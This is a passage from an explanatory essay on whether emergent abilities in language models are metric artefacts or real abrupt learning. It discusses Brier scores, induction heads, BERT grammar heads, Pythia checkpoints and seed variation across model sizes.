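The Brier score, which is central to the dispute, has the same problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues used it to rescore the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared. Du and colleagues reply that a model's Brier score can improve without the model having learned anything about the task.

They calculate the score by adding up the squared errors of all the options, where the target is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. (With two options, this gives twice the figure obtained from the correct option alone.) Take a four-option exam on which A, B, C and D are each correct equally often. A model that is always certain of A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions. On the rest it has an error of 1 on A and another error of 1 on the correct option, so it scores 2. Its average is

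0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5

A model that gives every option 0.25 scores

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Neither model's predictions depend on the question, even though the second model looks much better than the first because its Brier score is half as large.

Du and colleagues give only these two cases. The space between them is easy to fill in, because a model that gives the options fixed probabilities has an average Brier score of 0.5 plus the sum of the squares of those probabilities:

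| Probability of A / each other option | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.7 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Average probability of the correct option | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 1.44 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 3.46 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 1.39 |

If a family of models moved from left to right in this table as it grew, its Brier score and loss would improve smoothly, even though every model could answer questions correctly only by luck. The average probability of the correct option doesn't have this flaw, because it stays at exactly 0.25 for any model that ignores the question, however confident the model is.

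### Exam questions on both sides of the threshold

Du and colleagues applied both continuous measures to their checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, where accuracy stays at chance until the pre-training loss falls to about 2.2. The probability of the correct option also stayed at chance until that point and then rose. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score of a uniform guesser, and it beat that score only after the threshold. Du and colleagues also checked that the four answer letters are correct equally often in each set, so 0.75 is the right baseline.

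This is the best evidence against the metric account for these two tests. The answer is a single letter, so the score doesn't multiply the probabilities of several tokens, and the probability of the correct option has no cutoff that could hide a gradual gain.

In principle, the measure can also detect very small gains. If the probability of the correct option varies by about 0.1 from question to question, its average over MMLU's 14,042 questions has a random error of less than 0.001, so a gain of half a percentage point would be statistically clear, though hard to see on a graph scaled to show the whole later rise.

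Under the continuous measure, improvement still starts late, but it is gradual from then on. The sudden leap that a supporter of the dynamics account might expect in each skill doesn't appear, at least not in the average over a whole exam.

### What LaMDA's Brier scores can tell us

Du and colleagues also reinterpret the LaMDA result. The graph that Schaeffer and colleagues published covers four BIG-Bench tasks, with two, two, four and five answer options. Uniform guessing would give Brier scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer's team divided each score by the number of options, which would turn these baselines into 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. They suspect this because the smallest LaMDA model scores 0.25 on a task about Swahili proverbs. Without the division, that score would be far better than guessing, which is implausible for such a small model.

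If the division is correct, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing. The smooth curves for the smaller models could then show them becoming less overconfident without making any progress on the task.

This argument shows only a possibility, though, because a model with a worse Brier score than the guesser's may still know something. Suppose a model is always completely certain and picks the right option half the time on a four-option test. That is twice chance level, but its Brier score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, worse than the 0.75 of a model that gives every option a probability of 0.25. It would have to answer 62.5% of the questions correctly to match that score. The Brier score penalizes overconfidence so heavily that it can hide knowledge as well as suggest knowledge that isn't there.

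The gap between the loss on right and wrong options is more informative. If every option is correct equally often, this gap is zero for any model that ignores the question. Wei and colleagues plotted it for three LaMDA tasks, and it widened only around the point where accuracy rose. This agrees with the exam results. But the evidence is limited, because one of the three tasks has only 32 questions, so each question changes accuracy by three percentage points.

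### Smooth measures of something else

In 2023, Xia and colleagues found that the perplexity of correct options (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) improved smoothly on almost every BIG-Bench task. Du and colleagues make a similar objection to this work, pointing out that the perplexity of the wrong options was falling at the same time and that the two began to diverge only at the end of training.

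The probabilities a model assigns to right and wrong answers can easily rise together. For example, the model may learn that a short noun phrase usually follows a certain kind of question, which makes all four options more likely relative to other text. Suppose the probability of the correct option rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and that of one wrong option from 0.002 to 0.02. The model is then ten times as likely to write the correct answer, but it still picks the wrong one.

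Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as training compute increases, but only loosely. Among questions with the same probability for the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. We can be sure that the model gets a question right only when the correct option has more than half of the options' combined probability.

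A continuous measure can settle the dispute only if it still measures the ability in question. For a multiple-choice test, that ability is telling the right option from the wrong ones. The log-probability of the correct answer tracks compute closely, but it does not include the probabilities of the wrong options, so it is not enough on its own. For the same reason, the Brier score is risky without a baseline.

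The correct option's share, which Du and colleagues used on MMLU, passes this test. It also correlates much less strongly with compute than the log-probability does. But a weak correlation on single questions could come from noise, reversals or a sudden rise, so the forecasting results by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues are evidence that multiple-choice abilities are hard to predict, not that they appear suddenly.

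### When the task itself multiplies

For written answers, the disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the metric side's case with the sum 100 plus 278, where an answer of 376 is wrong but seems much closer than −9.34. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the three researchers behind the metric account, suggests measuring how well a model predicts each digit in turn. Jason Wei replies that only the right answer matters in arithmetic.

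Koyejo's question is more useful for finding out how a model learns, but Wei's answer is more useful for deciding whether to use the model, because an accounting program that gets three out of four digits right is less than three-quarters as useful as one that gets them all right.

In the Windows on Theory essay, computer scientist Boaz Barak uses this to argue that not all emergent abilities are mirages. Many real tasks require a model to get a series of things right. When a model reasons in writing, each step depends on the earlier ones, and a single mistake can send it off track. A model that must complete 50 steps succeeds about 0.5% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and 61% of the time if each is 99% reliable.

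Some tasks require every step to be correct, since a proof with one invalid step isn't a proof and a program with one fatal bug doesn't run. The probabilities of getting each step right multiply, as they do under exact match, but here the cause is the task rather than the choice of score. A more lenient score would measure something other than the valid proof or working program that people want.

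Schaeffer can accept most of this. He told Stanford HAI that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". A chain of reasoning can show a late rise in success without being more than its parts, because its reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its steps. Every step can improve smoothly while the number of correct proofs stays near zero and then climbs. Whether to call that an emergent ability is mostly a matter of definition. The metric account correctly describes how the model learned, but its critics are right that the model can now do something useful that it couldn't do before.

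Researchers disagree mainly about forecasting. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objects that Koyejo's team doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Barak adds that people often don't know how to divide a complex task into simple parts until somebody has solved it. Even if they could forecast a model's loss perfectly, they might still not know which new tasks it would solve with ten times as much compute.

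We know the parts of an arithmetic problem. Hu and colleagues forecast success on programming problems without knowing their parts, by measuring success rates that were tiny and already rising. That method doesn't help if the smaller models never succeed.

### Averages that hide a weak step

Partial credit is less reliable than it looks because the steps of a task are rarely equally difficult. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a model is 99% reliable on nine of them and 10% reliable on the last. It completes the whole task 9% of the time. If it then suddenly learns the difficult step and becomes 90% reliable on it, its success rate on the whole task rises to 82%, but its average reliability per step rises only from 90% to 98%.

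Here the jump in learning is clear in the strict score but barely visible in the lenient one, the reverse of the usual complaint about exact match. This matters for the GPT-3 experiment because token edit distance adds up the errors in all the digits. If a larger model suddenly learned to carry, only the digits that depend on a carry would improve abruptly, and the total would change much less. Koyejo's digit-by-digit question is therefore a better test than the edit distance of the whole answer. It would be better still to separate the digits that need a carry from those that don't.

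Wei and colleagues say that in reasoning tasks, the quality of the intermediate steps also rises suddenly above chance. Strict scoring of final answers might explain a jump in final-answer accuracy, but it can't explain a jump in the quality of the steps. If Wei and colleagues are right, at least some of the factors in the product jump as well.

### Composing shapes, colours and sizes

Wei and colleagues also suggested settling the matter with an experiment that builds an artificial task out of several smaller ones and measures how each improves. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) did something close to this with image models in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, on simple drawings that combine a shape (circle or triangle), a colour (red or blue) and a size (large or small).

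This gives eight combinations, and in the basic set-up the model needs only four of them as training examples: the large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property. A large blue triangle is not in the training set but differs from a training example in only one property, while a small blue triangle differs from every training example in at least two.

The model first memorised the training combinations of properties, then learned to draw new ones in order of their distance from the training set. Combinations that were rarer in the training data took considerably more training. The ability to combine properties seemed to appear suddenly. Okawa and colleagues attribute this apparent suddenness to multiplication, since a drawing is right only if its shape, colour and size are all right. They propose that the same effect explains part of what people call emergence in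 larger generative models.

The accuracy score is the product of three probabilities, which come from classifiers trained to recognise the shape, colour and size in a drawing. A critic could object that the multiplication is built into the score, and that averaging the probabilities instead would make the curve smoother. The defence is that someone who asked for a small blue triangle hasn't got one if the triangle is red. I find that convincing, because the score multiplies only the properties that the request requires together.

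However, multiplying only three probabilities does little to make a rise look sudden. If all three rise from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, their product goes from 0.13 to 0.34 and then to 0.73, which is a slightly curved but still gradual increase. For the product to rise abruptly, at least one of the separate skills would also have to improve quickly, so the experiment doesn't rule out the dynamics account.

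Okawa and colleagues compare their small models to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience, which are useful for finding mechanisms but don't give results that apply directly to humans. They also follow networks during training, so their results leave open what happens from one model size to the next.

### Composition inside a single answer

In Quanta Magazine, Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, praised the metric account for separating the parts of multistep tasks. But he thinks jumps still appear in the literature under continuous metrics, and even "when you have one-step predictions". The exam results from Du and colleagues are a good example of a late start in a one-step prediction.

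A one-letter answer can still depend on several pieces of knowledge, though. Suppose a four-option question requires the model to know several separate facts, and the model guesses if any of them is missing. If it knows each fact with probability f and the question needs m facts, the average probability of the correct option is 0.25 + 0.75 × f^m. These are invented values:

| Share of facts known, f | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
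|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need one fact | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Questions that need four facts | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

In the bottom row, the model learns gradually, but a continuous measure that correctly compares right and wrong options stays almost flat until the model has learned nearly a third of the facts, then rises. So although the exam results make it unlikely that the score causes the late start, they don't show that models learn the underlying skills suddenly.

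A survey of BIG-Bench by Wei and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that composition explains most jumps. They sorted the tasks by keyword, and the five keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. They were surprised that arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares.

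Tasks with the keyword "multi-step" were often too hard for any model to beat chance. This fits the composition explanation well, because accuracy on a long chain of steps stays near zero until every step is reliable. But it is hard to see why identifying the sense of a word in a sentence should take more steps than arithmetic. Most keywords covered fewer than 20 tasks, and two of the researchers decided by eye which tasks were emergent, so this is weak evidence at best.

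Whether a jump appears can also depend on whether one measures the model's performance or its internal weights. Windows on Theory describes an experiment on parity tasks by Barak and his colleagues, in which the error and the loss both dropped abruptly. Because the loss is continuous, the jump met the dynamics account's criterion. Yet the network's weights on the relevant bits had been growing more gradually. Barak's team could measure this because they knew which bits were relevant, but nobody has a comparable list of weights to watch for an exam question.

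## Abrupt learning observed inside language-model training

Researchers know which parts of a transformer language model produce one simple ability, continuing a text by repeating something from earlier in it. The circuit that does this forms so quickly that it leaves a bump in the average training loss. A scoring threshold can't cause this bump, because the loss has no threshold.

### Induction heads

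An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which moves information from some tokens to others. In an induction circuit, a previous-token head in one layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. An induction head in a later layer then finds an earlier position whose record matches the current token, and raises the probability of the token at that position. If a text has already mentioned Zanzibar, which the tokenizer splits into "Zan" and "zibar", the circuit predicts "zibar" the next time "Zan" appears.

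Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which shows how much a model gains from the extra context. The gap was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period in which the gap cleared 0.15 and rose to 0.4.

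How abrupt this looks depends on the length of the run. The window covers 1–2% of training for the large models but a quarter for the small ones, which trained on only about 10 billion tokens. The small models also give better evidence about the shape of the rise, because Olsson and colleagues saved 200 evenly spaced snapshots of each, about 50 of them inside the window. They saved only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, at intervals that kept doubling. For most of the large models, the relevant snapshots are at 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one of these is inside the window.

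Not every prediction improved. Olsson and colleagues tested a model on the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs Potter" appears after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". The model became worse at predicting "Potter" there, as expected if it had just learned to repeat the word that had followed "Mrs" earlier.

Transformers with a single layer can't form the circuit, and their loss curves have no bump. Olsson and colleagues tested the connection by changing the architecture so that each head could match against a token and the one before it at once, without a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then gained from context as well, and deeper models did so earlier in training. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the gain from context. For large models, Olsson and colleagues have mainly correlational evidence.

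In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says his team tested the description of the circuit in two-layer models by replacing each head's attention with an idealised version. An exact previous-token pattern preserved 99% of the first head's effect on the loss, and a simple matching rule preserved about 65% of the second's. The description is therefore nearly complete for the first head and rougher for the second.

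The architecture change is the most useful result for the dynamics account. When the network no longer has to learn the first part of the circuit, the second part forms sooner, as expected if the two are factors of a product and neither can grow much until the other does. But the same would happen in any circuit where one part is useless without the other, whether or not their strengths multiply.

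### Why the circuit forms suddenly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) noted that researchers still knew relatively little about how induction heads emerge. Several later experiments are relevant to this question.

The closest match to the product model is in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), which describes a transformer's training through 19 numbers called pseudo-parameters. Three of them drive the drop in the loss and together implement an induction head. Training only these three produced nearly the same drop, slightly earlier, so the rest of the network isn't needed to explain why the drop is sudden. But information in an attention circuit usually passes through a softmax, so three parameters that depend on each other won't necessarily follow the equation for a simple product.

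The softmax may matter a great deal to abrupt learning. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares softmax attention with linear attention, which omits the softmax, on a copying task with training sets of different sizes. With softmax, the loss dropped discontinuously at a training-set size of about 300. With linear attention, it fell quickly but continuously, levelled off and then fell again slowly. Linear attention also multiplies weights together, so multiplication alone doesn't seem to produce this jump. The comparison with the product model is indirect, though, because that model describes change over training time and this experiment varies the amount of data.

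Another possible cause of the wait is a simpler solution that the model learns first. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers trained on sequences in which each token depends on the one before it, according to rules the model has to infer from the sequence. The models first gave every token the same probability, then settled on predicting whichever tokens had been common so far in the sequence, and later switched rapidly to using pairs of tokens. The paper presents evidence that the simpler solution delays the better one, which does not happen in the product model.

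*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that no special batch of text sets off the change. The training examples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over the run, even though the heads appeared suddenly. Influential examples from earlier or later in training also worked in the critical window, and the circuit kept developing with 95% of the examples in that window masked. The paper describes this as steady accumulation. This fits the product model well, because skill strength in that model grows by a constant factor throughout the plateau and needs no trigger. However, a slow search for the right attention pattern could produce the same observations.

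*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that a simple equation using only batch size and context length can predict when the heads form. How often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat in the data also strongly affects their formation. The equation holds whatever the size of the model, which agrees with Olsson and colleagues' finding that the heads form in the same window of training across model sizes. Induction heads are therefore a clear example of an ability that arrives suddenly in training without a jump from small models to large ones, since any transformer with at least two layers seems to learn it early.

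### Grammar in a masked model

The second well-known case comes from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained three copies with different random seeds and found a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. That interval is about 1% of the million steps they scheduled, or 3% of the 300,000 they analysed.

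Just as the fall began, some attention heads started to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a noun and its adjective. To measure this, Chen and colleagues used the attention to infer which word each word depends on, and compared the result with a correct grammatical analysis. This score rose sharply and levelled off while the loss was still falling. Accuracy then rose rapidly on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one.

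The metric account could explain a jump in BLiMP accuracy, because that score has a threshold for each pair of sentences, but it can't explain the fall in the loss. Chen and colleagues also report that the transitions remain under continuous measures, and when they plot the results against the size of the network's weights instead of the number of training steps.

They then changed the training objective to penalise or reward attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

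| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the specialised heads are necessary for complex grammar. That is a little strong, since the model with suppressed heads still scored 67% on BLiMP, where guessing scores 50%. They accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The heads clearly help, however, and as with the induction circuit, the internal structure forms before the ability that depends on it.

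The other rows are harder to fit into the product model. Briefly suppressing the heads made the model slightly better at 100,000 steps, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Suppressing them for long enough prevented the later spike in grammatical attention. Without the heads, the model adopted a different strategy sooner, at around 6,000 steps. The two strategies therefore seem to compete, whereas skills in the product model are independent. The BERT results are good evidence that abrupt learning occurs, but much weaker evidence that the product model explains it.

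*Attention Head Specialization* (2026) proposes a statistical explanation for the same event. It treats the sudden change during training as a sign that a network needs a threshold amount of training data before its heads specialise. In the product model, by contrast, the data are sufficient from the start, and the delay is only the time the weights take to grow. The paper acknowledges that finite experiments can't establish a true phase transition, and that other abilities may appear suddenly because of the training process alone.

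### The probability of one token in Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues directly measured the probability of the correct token in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. One of their prompts counts from 1 to 9, starts again and stops at 8. The probability of the correct next token, 9, stayed very low for a while and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. After the first few, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so such a jump takes less than 1% of training.

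A jump between two checkpoints could still be gradual on a finer scale. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found the public Pythia checkpoints too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to show how induction heads develop, so it used a newly trained 14-million-parameter model, saved every 100 steps. The total amount of training doubles between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and a skill in the product model needs about one doubling to rise. A jump between steps 50,000 and 51,000 would be much more remarkable, because the total amount of training grows by only 2%.

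Baherwani and colleagues tested what had changed by inserting the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before it. This recovered most of the missing probability. No single head was enough, and the counting prompt needed both a previous-token head and a copying head. They chose the 16 heads because each raised the probability on that same prompt, so some improvement was expected, but its size shows that attention was the main limit on the earlier checkpoint.

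Their artificial tasks suggest why attention takes so long to learn. In one, the model predicts rows of coloured cells, where each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The loss plateaued for longer on longer rows, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the model's attention towards the relevant cells, as they had for parity problems, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length. They adapted this method from 2025 work by Gopalani and Hu, who found that the loss of small transformers stays flat until they learn the correct attention pattern, then falls rapidly.

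This looks more like a slow search for the right inputs than the effect of two small parameters being multiplied together. Both can occur at once, as in Zucchet and colleagues' simplified attention model, where the wait also grew with the number of tokens that attention was spread over.

Baherwani and colleagues studied mostly single prompts in the Pythia experiments, which limits comparison with benchmark scores. They did so because different prompts for the same task jumped at different times, and an average over many of them can rise gradually. The prompts do share some heads. In the largest model, the sets of 16 heads for two copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads.

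A model sometimes gets worse at a task before it improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on choosing between the two names in sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the model's average loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68, but its accuracy on the names dropped below chance before recovering.

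Accuracy's threshold can't make steady improvement look like a decline. If the correct name's share of the probability had grown on every sentence, accuracy could only have risen or stayed the same, so the model must have shifted towards the wrong name on some sentences for a while. This contradicts the idea that every skill improves smoothly when the loss falls smoothly, although a temporary decline differs from a sudden improvement.

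### Whole words in a Shakespeare model

The evidence for some reported transitions is weaker. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five random seeds. They report a sudden reorganisation between epochs 230 and 250 of 600, visible when epochs are plotted on a linear axis. Around this time, the average length of the model's correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the number of distinct incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. The training and validation losses stayed smooth throughout.

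The metric account predicts a smooth loss with a jump in the output. Hong and Hong's measures are based on counts of whole words, although they argue that the measures are continuous and so escape this objection. To produce "you", the model must get three characters right in a row, and "yo" counts as an error. By default the model also wrote the most probable character each time, so a small change in probabilities could replace one fragment with a complete word throughout the sample.

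Hong and Hong's main statistic has a more serious problem. They cut the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for events scattered at random over time. During training, it fell below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect ones. They interpret this as correct words becoming regular and errors becoming random.

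However, a window of 21 words can't contain more than 21 correct ones. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the mean number of correct words is 21q and the variance is 21q(1 − q), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − q. For incorrect words it is q. When q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the ratio for incorrect words does the reverse, even though the words are just as random as before. This calculation is not in the paper. The ratio may therefore have changed only because correct words became more common, so the smooth loss is the more informative result.

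### How wide the transitions are

The cases differ in how long the change takes and how much of the run it fills:

| Models | What changed | When | Share of the run | End divided by start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers (Olsson and colleagues) | Loss gap between early and late tokens | 2.5–5 billion tokens | 25% | 2 |
| Large transformers (Olsson and colleagues) | The same loss gap | 2.5–5 billion tokens | 1–2% | 2 |
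| BERT (Chen and colleagues) | Average loss | Steps 20,000–30,000 | 1% of the schedule | 1.5 |
| Pythia (Baherwani and colleagues) | Probability of one token | Between two checkpoints | Under 1% | Depends on the step |
| Shakespeare model (Hong and Hong) | Counts of whole words | Epochs 230–250 | 3% | 1.1 |

A linear axis shows the share of the training run that a change takes, but this share depends on when the developers stop training. The ratio of the change's end point to its start point does not, and it corresponds to the width on a logarithmic axis. Induction heads form over one doubling of training, a ratio of 2, which is close to the 1.9 of the two-parameter product model with a starting strength of 0.001. With three equal factors and the same starting strength, the ratio would be about 1.25.

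BERT's 1.5 falls between the two, so the widths are compatible with products of a few parameters. But almost any width would be compatible, because a smaller starting strength brings the ratio closer to 1. The studies also date the start and end of a change differently. A better test would be to fit a constant to one skill and then predict the timing of others, as Nam and colleagues did on parity tasks.

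Researchers also tend to write about the skills that jump. In the checkpoints that Du and colleagues tested, scores on eight of the twelve benchmarks improved from the start. Kangaslahti and colleagues saw mostly smooth loss curves for groups of related tokens, and the sudden changes they found were hidden within those curves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, notes that behaviour and internal mechanism need not change at the same time or equally abruptly.

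The clear cases are also similar. Induction heads, Pythia's repeated numbers and the recall task that Daniels and colleagues gave to small transformers all involve finding something earlier in the text and using it again. BERT's grammatical heads also depend on attention to particular words. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to more sophisticated abilities or to models with more than a billion parameters. Three-digit addition is a different kind of task, and none of these experiments tracks the probability of a correct sum while a general-purpose language model trains.

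## Why a jump appears across model sizes

The most famous jumps, including GPT-3's in arithmetic, come from comparing fully trained models of different sizes. The sigmoid in the dynamics account describes a single network as it trains, so it can't explain these jumps on its own. For a jump to appear across sizes, small models must still lack the skill when their training ends.

### Too few examples or too few units

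A network may never learn a skill if it sees too few examples of the skill or has too few hidden units to compute it. The basic product model by Nam and colleagues avoids both problems because it starts with ready-made skill functions. It needs only one example and two parameters per skill.

A real network has to build each function out of pieces. A simplified model can imitate this by splitting every skill function into equal blocks. The number of blocks was chosen to match experiments on a network that learned a single parity task. About 800 blocks fitted the experiments with limited data, and 4 fitted those with limited hidden units. The same numbers were then used to predict the results for a network with five tasks.

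If the training set contains d examples of a skill, and training continues until nothing changes any more, their formula for the skill strength is

R = S·(1 − √(1 − d/800)) if d < 800, and S otherwise

With 400 examples R is only 29% of its target S, and the last 80 examples raise it from 68% to 100%.

With unlimited data but only h hidden units, the strength of the k-th most common skill is

R = 0 if h ≤ 4(k − 1)

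R = S·(h/4 − (k − 1)) if h is between 4(k − 1) and 4k

R = S if h ≥ 4k

The most common skill uses the first four units, the second skill the next four, and so on. For five tasks with a frequency exponent α of 0.6, the two formulas give:

| Skill | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 59% | 20% | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Size of training set needed | 1,350 | 4,100 | 7,800 | 12,400 | 17,700 |
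| Hidden units needed | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

The jump in these results comes from a shortage of examples or units and does not depend on the sigmoid. Nam and colleagues show that a model with one parameter per building block ends up with the same skill strengths, even though its skills improve from the start of training.

The data formula seems to exaggerate the jump, however. In the same derivation, the error on a skill falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 800 examples. Nam and colleagues convert this error into a strength as if the output were a weakened copy of the right answer. But with too few examples, the output also contains errors that have nothing to do with the right answer. Calculating the strength directly, as they do for hidden units, gives R = S·d/800 on average, which is another straight line. (This correction is not in their paper.)

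The network they trained learned skills even more abruptly than the published curve shows, particularly when it had few examples of a skill. They suspect that the network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the common skills. The model therefore predicts roughly how much data a skill needs, but not how suddenly the network learns it.

The number of hidden units explains a sharp jump more clearly. Each skill takes four units, so the larger the network, the smaller the proportional increase needed to add a skill. The second skill goes from absent to complete as the network doubles from 4 to 8 units, while the 100th would do so between 396 and 400 units, an increase of 1%. On a logarithmic axis, the 100th skill's rise would be almost vertical, and R has no cutoff that could have caused it.

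This calculation assumes that networks always use their units for the most common skills first, but real networks don't quite do that. Nam and colleagues list ten runs with 10 hidden units, where the formula predicts two complete skills and a third at half strength. In nine of the runs, the third skill reached between 52% and 92% of its target, though one of these runs learned almost none of the second skill. The tenth run learned the fourth skill instead of the third. Nam and colleagues suggest that the starting weights sometimes favour a rarer skill. Networks of the same size, trained on the same tasks, can therefore learn different skills.

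### Wide gaps between the tested sizes

A gradual rise can also look like a jump if nobody tests the sizes in between. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested have 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The gap between the two largest models covers just over half of that range on a logarithmic axis. If the midpoints of the rises in different skills were spread evenly along the axis, about half would fall in that gap.

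In the following invented example, a score follows a smooth S-shaped curve against the logarithm of model size, and takes a 25-fold increase in size to climb from 10% to 90%:

| Parameters | 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 13B | 30B | 70B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 21 | 46 | 73 | 90 |

The rise looks ordinary across all seven models, but it looks like a sudden breakthrough across only the four sizes from the GPT-3 tests, where the scores are 0.2, 1, 10 and 90.

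The gap also inflates the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used on BIG-Bench. The score is about 10 for the four models, whereas a rise in equal steps would give 3. For all seven models, it is about 6, the same as equal steps would give.

The four scores would fit equally well with a skill that switched on at 30 billion parameters. Testing more sizes could help settle the question, but only if two models of the same size would score about the same.

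### Hundreds of runs at each size

Developers usually train only one model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that each network either learns a skill or fails to, and that larger networks are more likely to learn it. The probability of learning the skill can rise gradually with size even when the scores of single networks jump.

The researchers reject part of both main accounts. They claim that the jumps remain under continuous measures, contrary to the metric account. They also claim that a jump often appears at a much larger model size than the one at which the skill becomes learnable, contrary to the usual picture of emergence.

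In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, with 200 random seeds for each size. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote their answers from the last digit to the first and received hints that marked each digit's position. The researchers varied either the number of attention heads per layer or the number of layers, each from 1 to 12.

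At the smallest sizes, every run failed on 40 digits. At many of the larger sizes, the runs split into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group. As size increased, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high, while the average over all runs rose more smoothly. The share of runs above 20% accuracy also rose gradually, except for a jump between two and three layers. The average accuracy of those runs rose gradually too.

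A simple example shows how this could produce the published graphs. Suppose five model sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a skill, and a model scores 90% if it learns the skill and 0 if it doesn't. The average score then rises in even steps from 9% to 81%. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing one clean jump from 0 to 90%, and a 41% chance of seeing the score fall back to 0 at some larger size.

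Zhao and colleagues found both abrupt and smooth curves on a second task, in which models count from one number to another. With one seed, performance jumped between two sizes, and with another it rose almost in a straight line. These were the most extreme of 250 seeds, so they show how much the curves can differ rather than a typical curve. The same seed also gives unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so the points on each curve come from models whose starting weights were drawn separately.

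### Are the two groups an effect of exact match?

Exact match can split runs into two groups even when there is no gap between their losses. Suppose the loss per token varies from 0.0001 to 1 across runs, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. On a 40-token answer, about a third of the runs would score below 10% and another third above 90%.

To check for this, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test problems. This measure is continuous because the largest of several smoothly changing numbers can't suddenly jump. They used the highest loss because most digits are right even in a failed answer, so an average over all the tokens would hide the mistakes.

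The addition runs still formed two groups, which is strong evidence that exact match did not create the split. The counting results are less clear. At the size where accuracy was most clearly divided, about a quarter of the runs failed, and their losses formed only a broad hump above a long tail.

### The smallest model that can learn the skill

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the minimum capacity, the smallest size at which any run learns the skill. They compared the full distribution of results at each size with that of the largest models. On addition, the difference shrank sharply at three layers, or at two heads per layer, because highly accurate runs first appeared there. Success became the most common result only at larger sizes.

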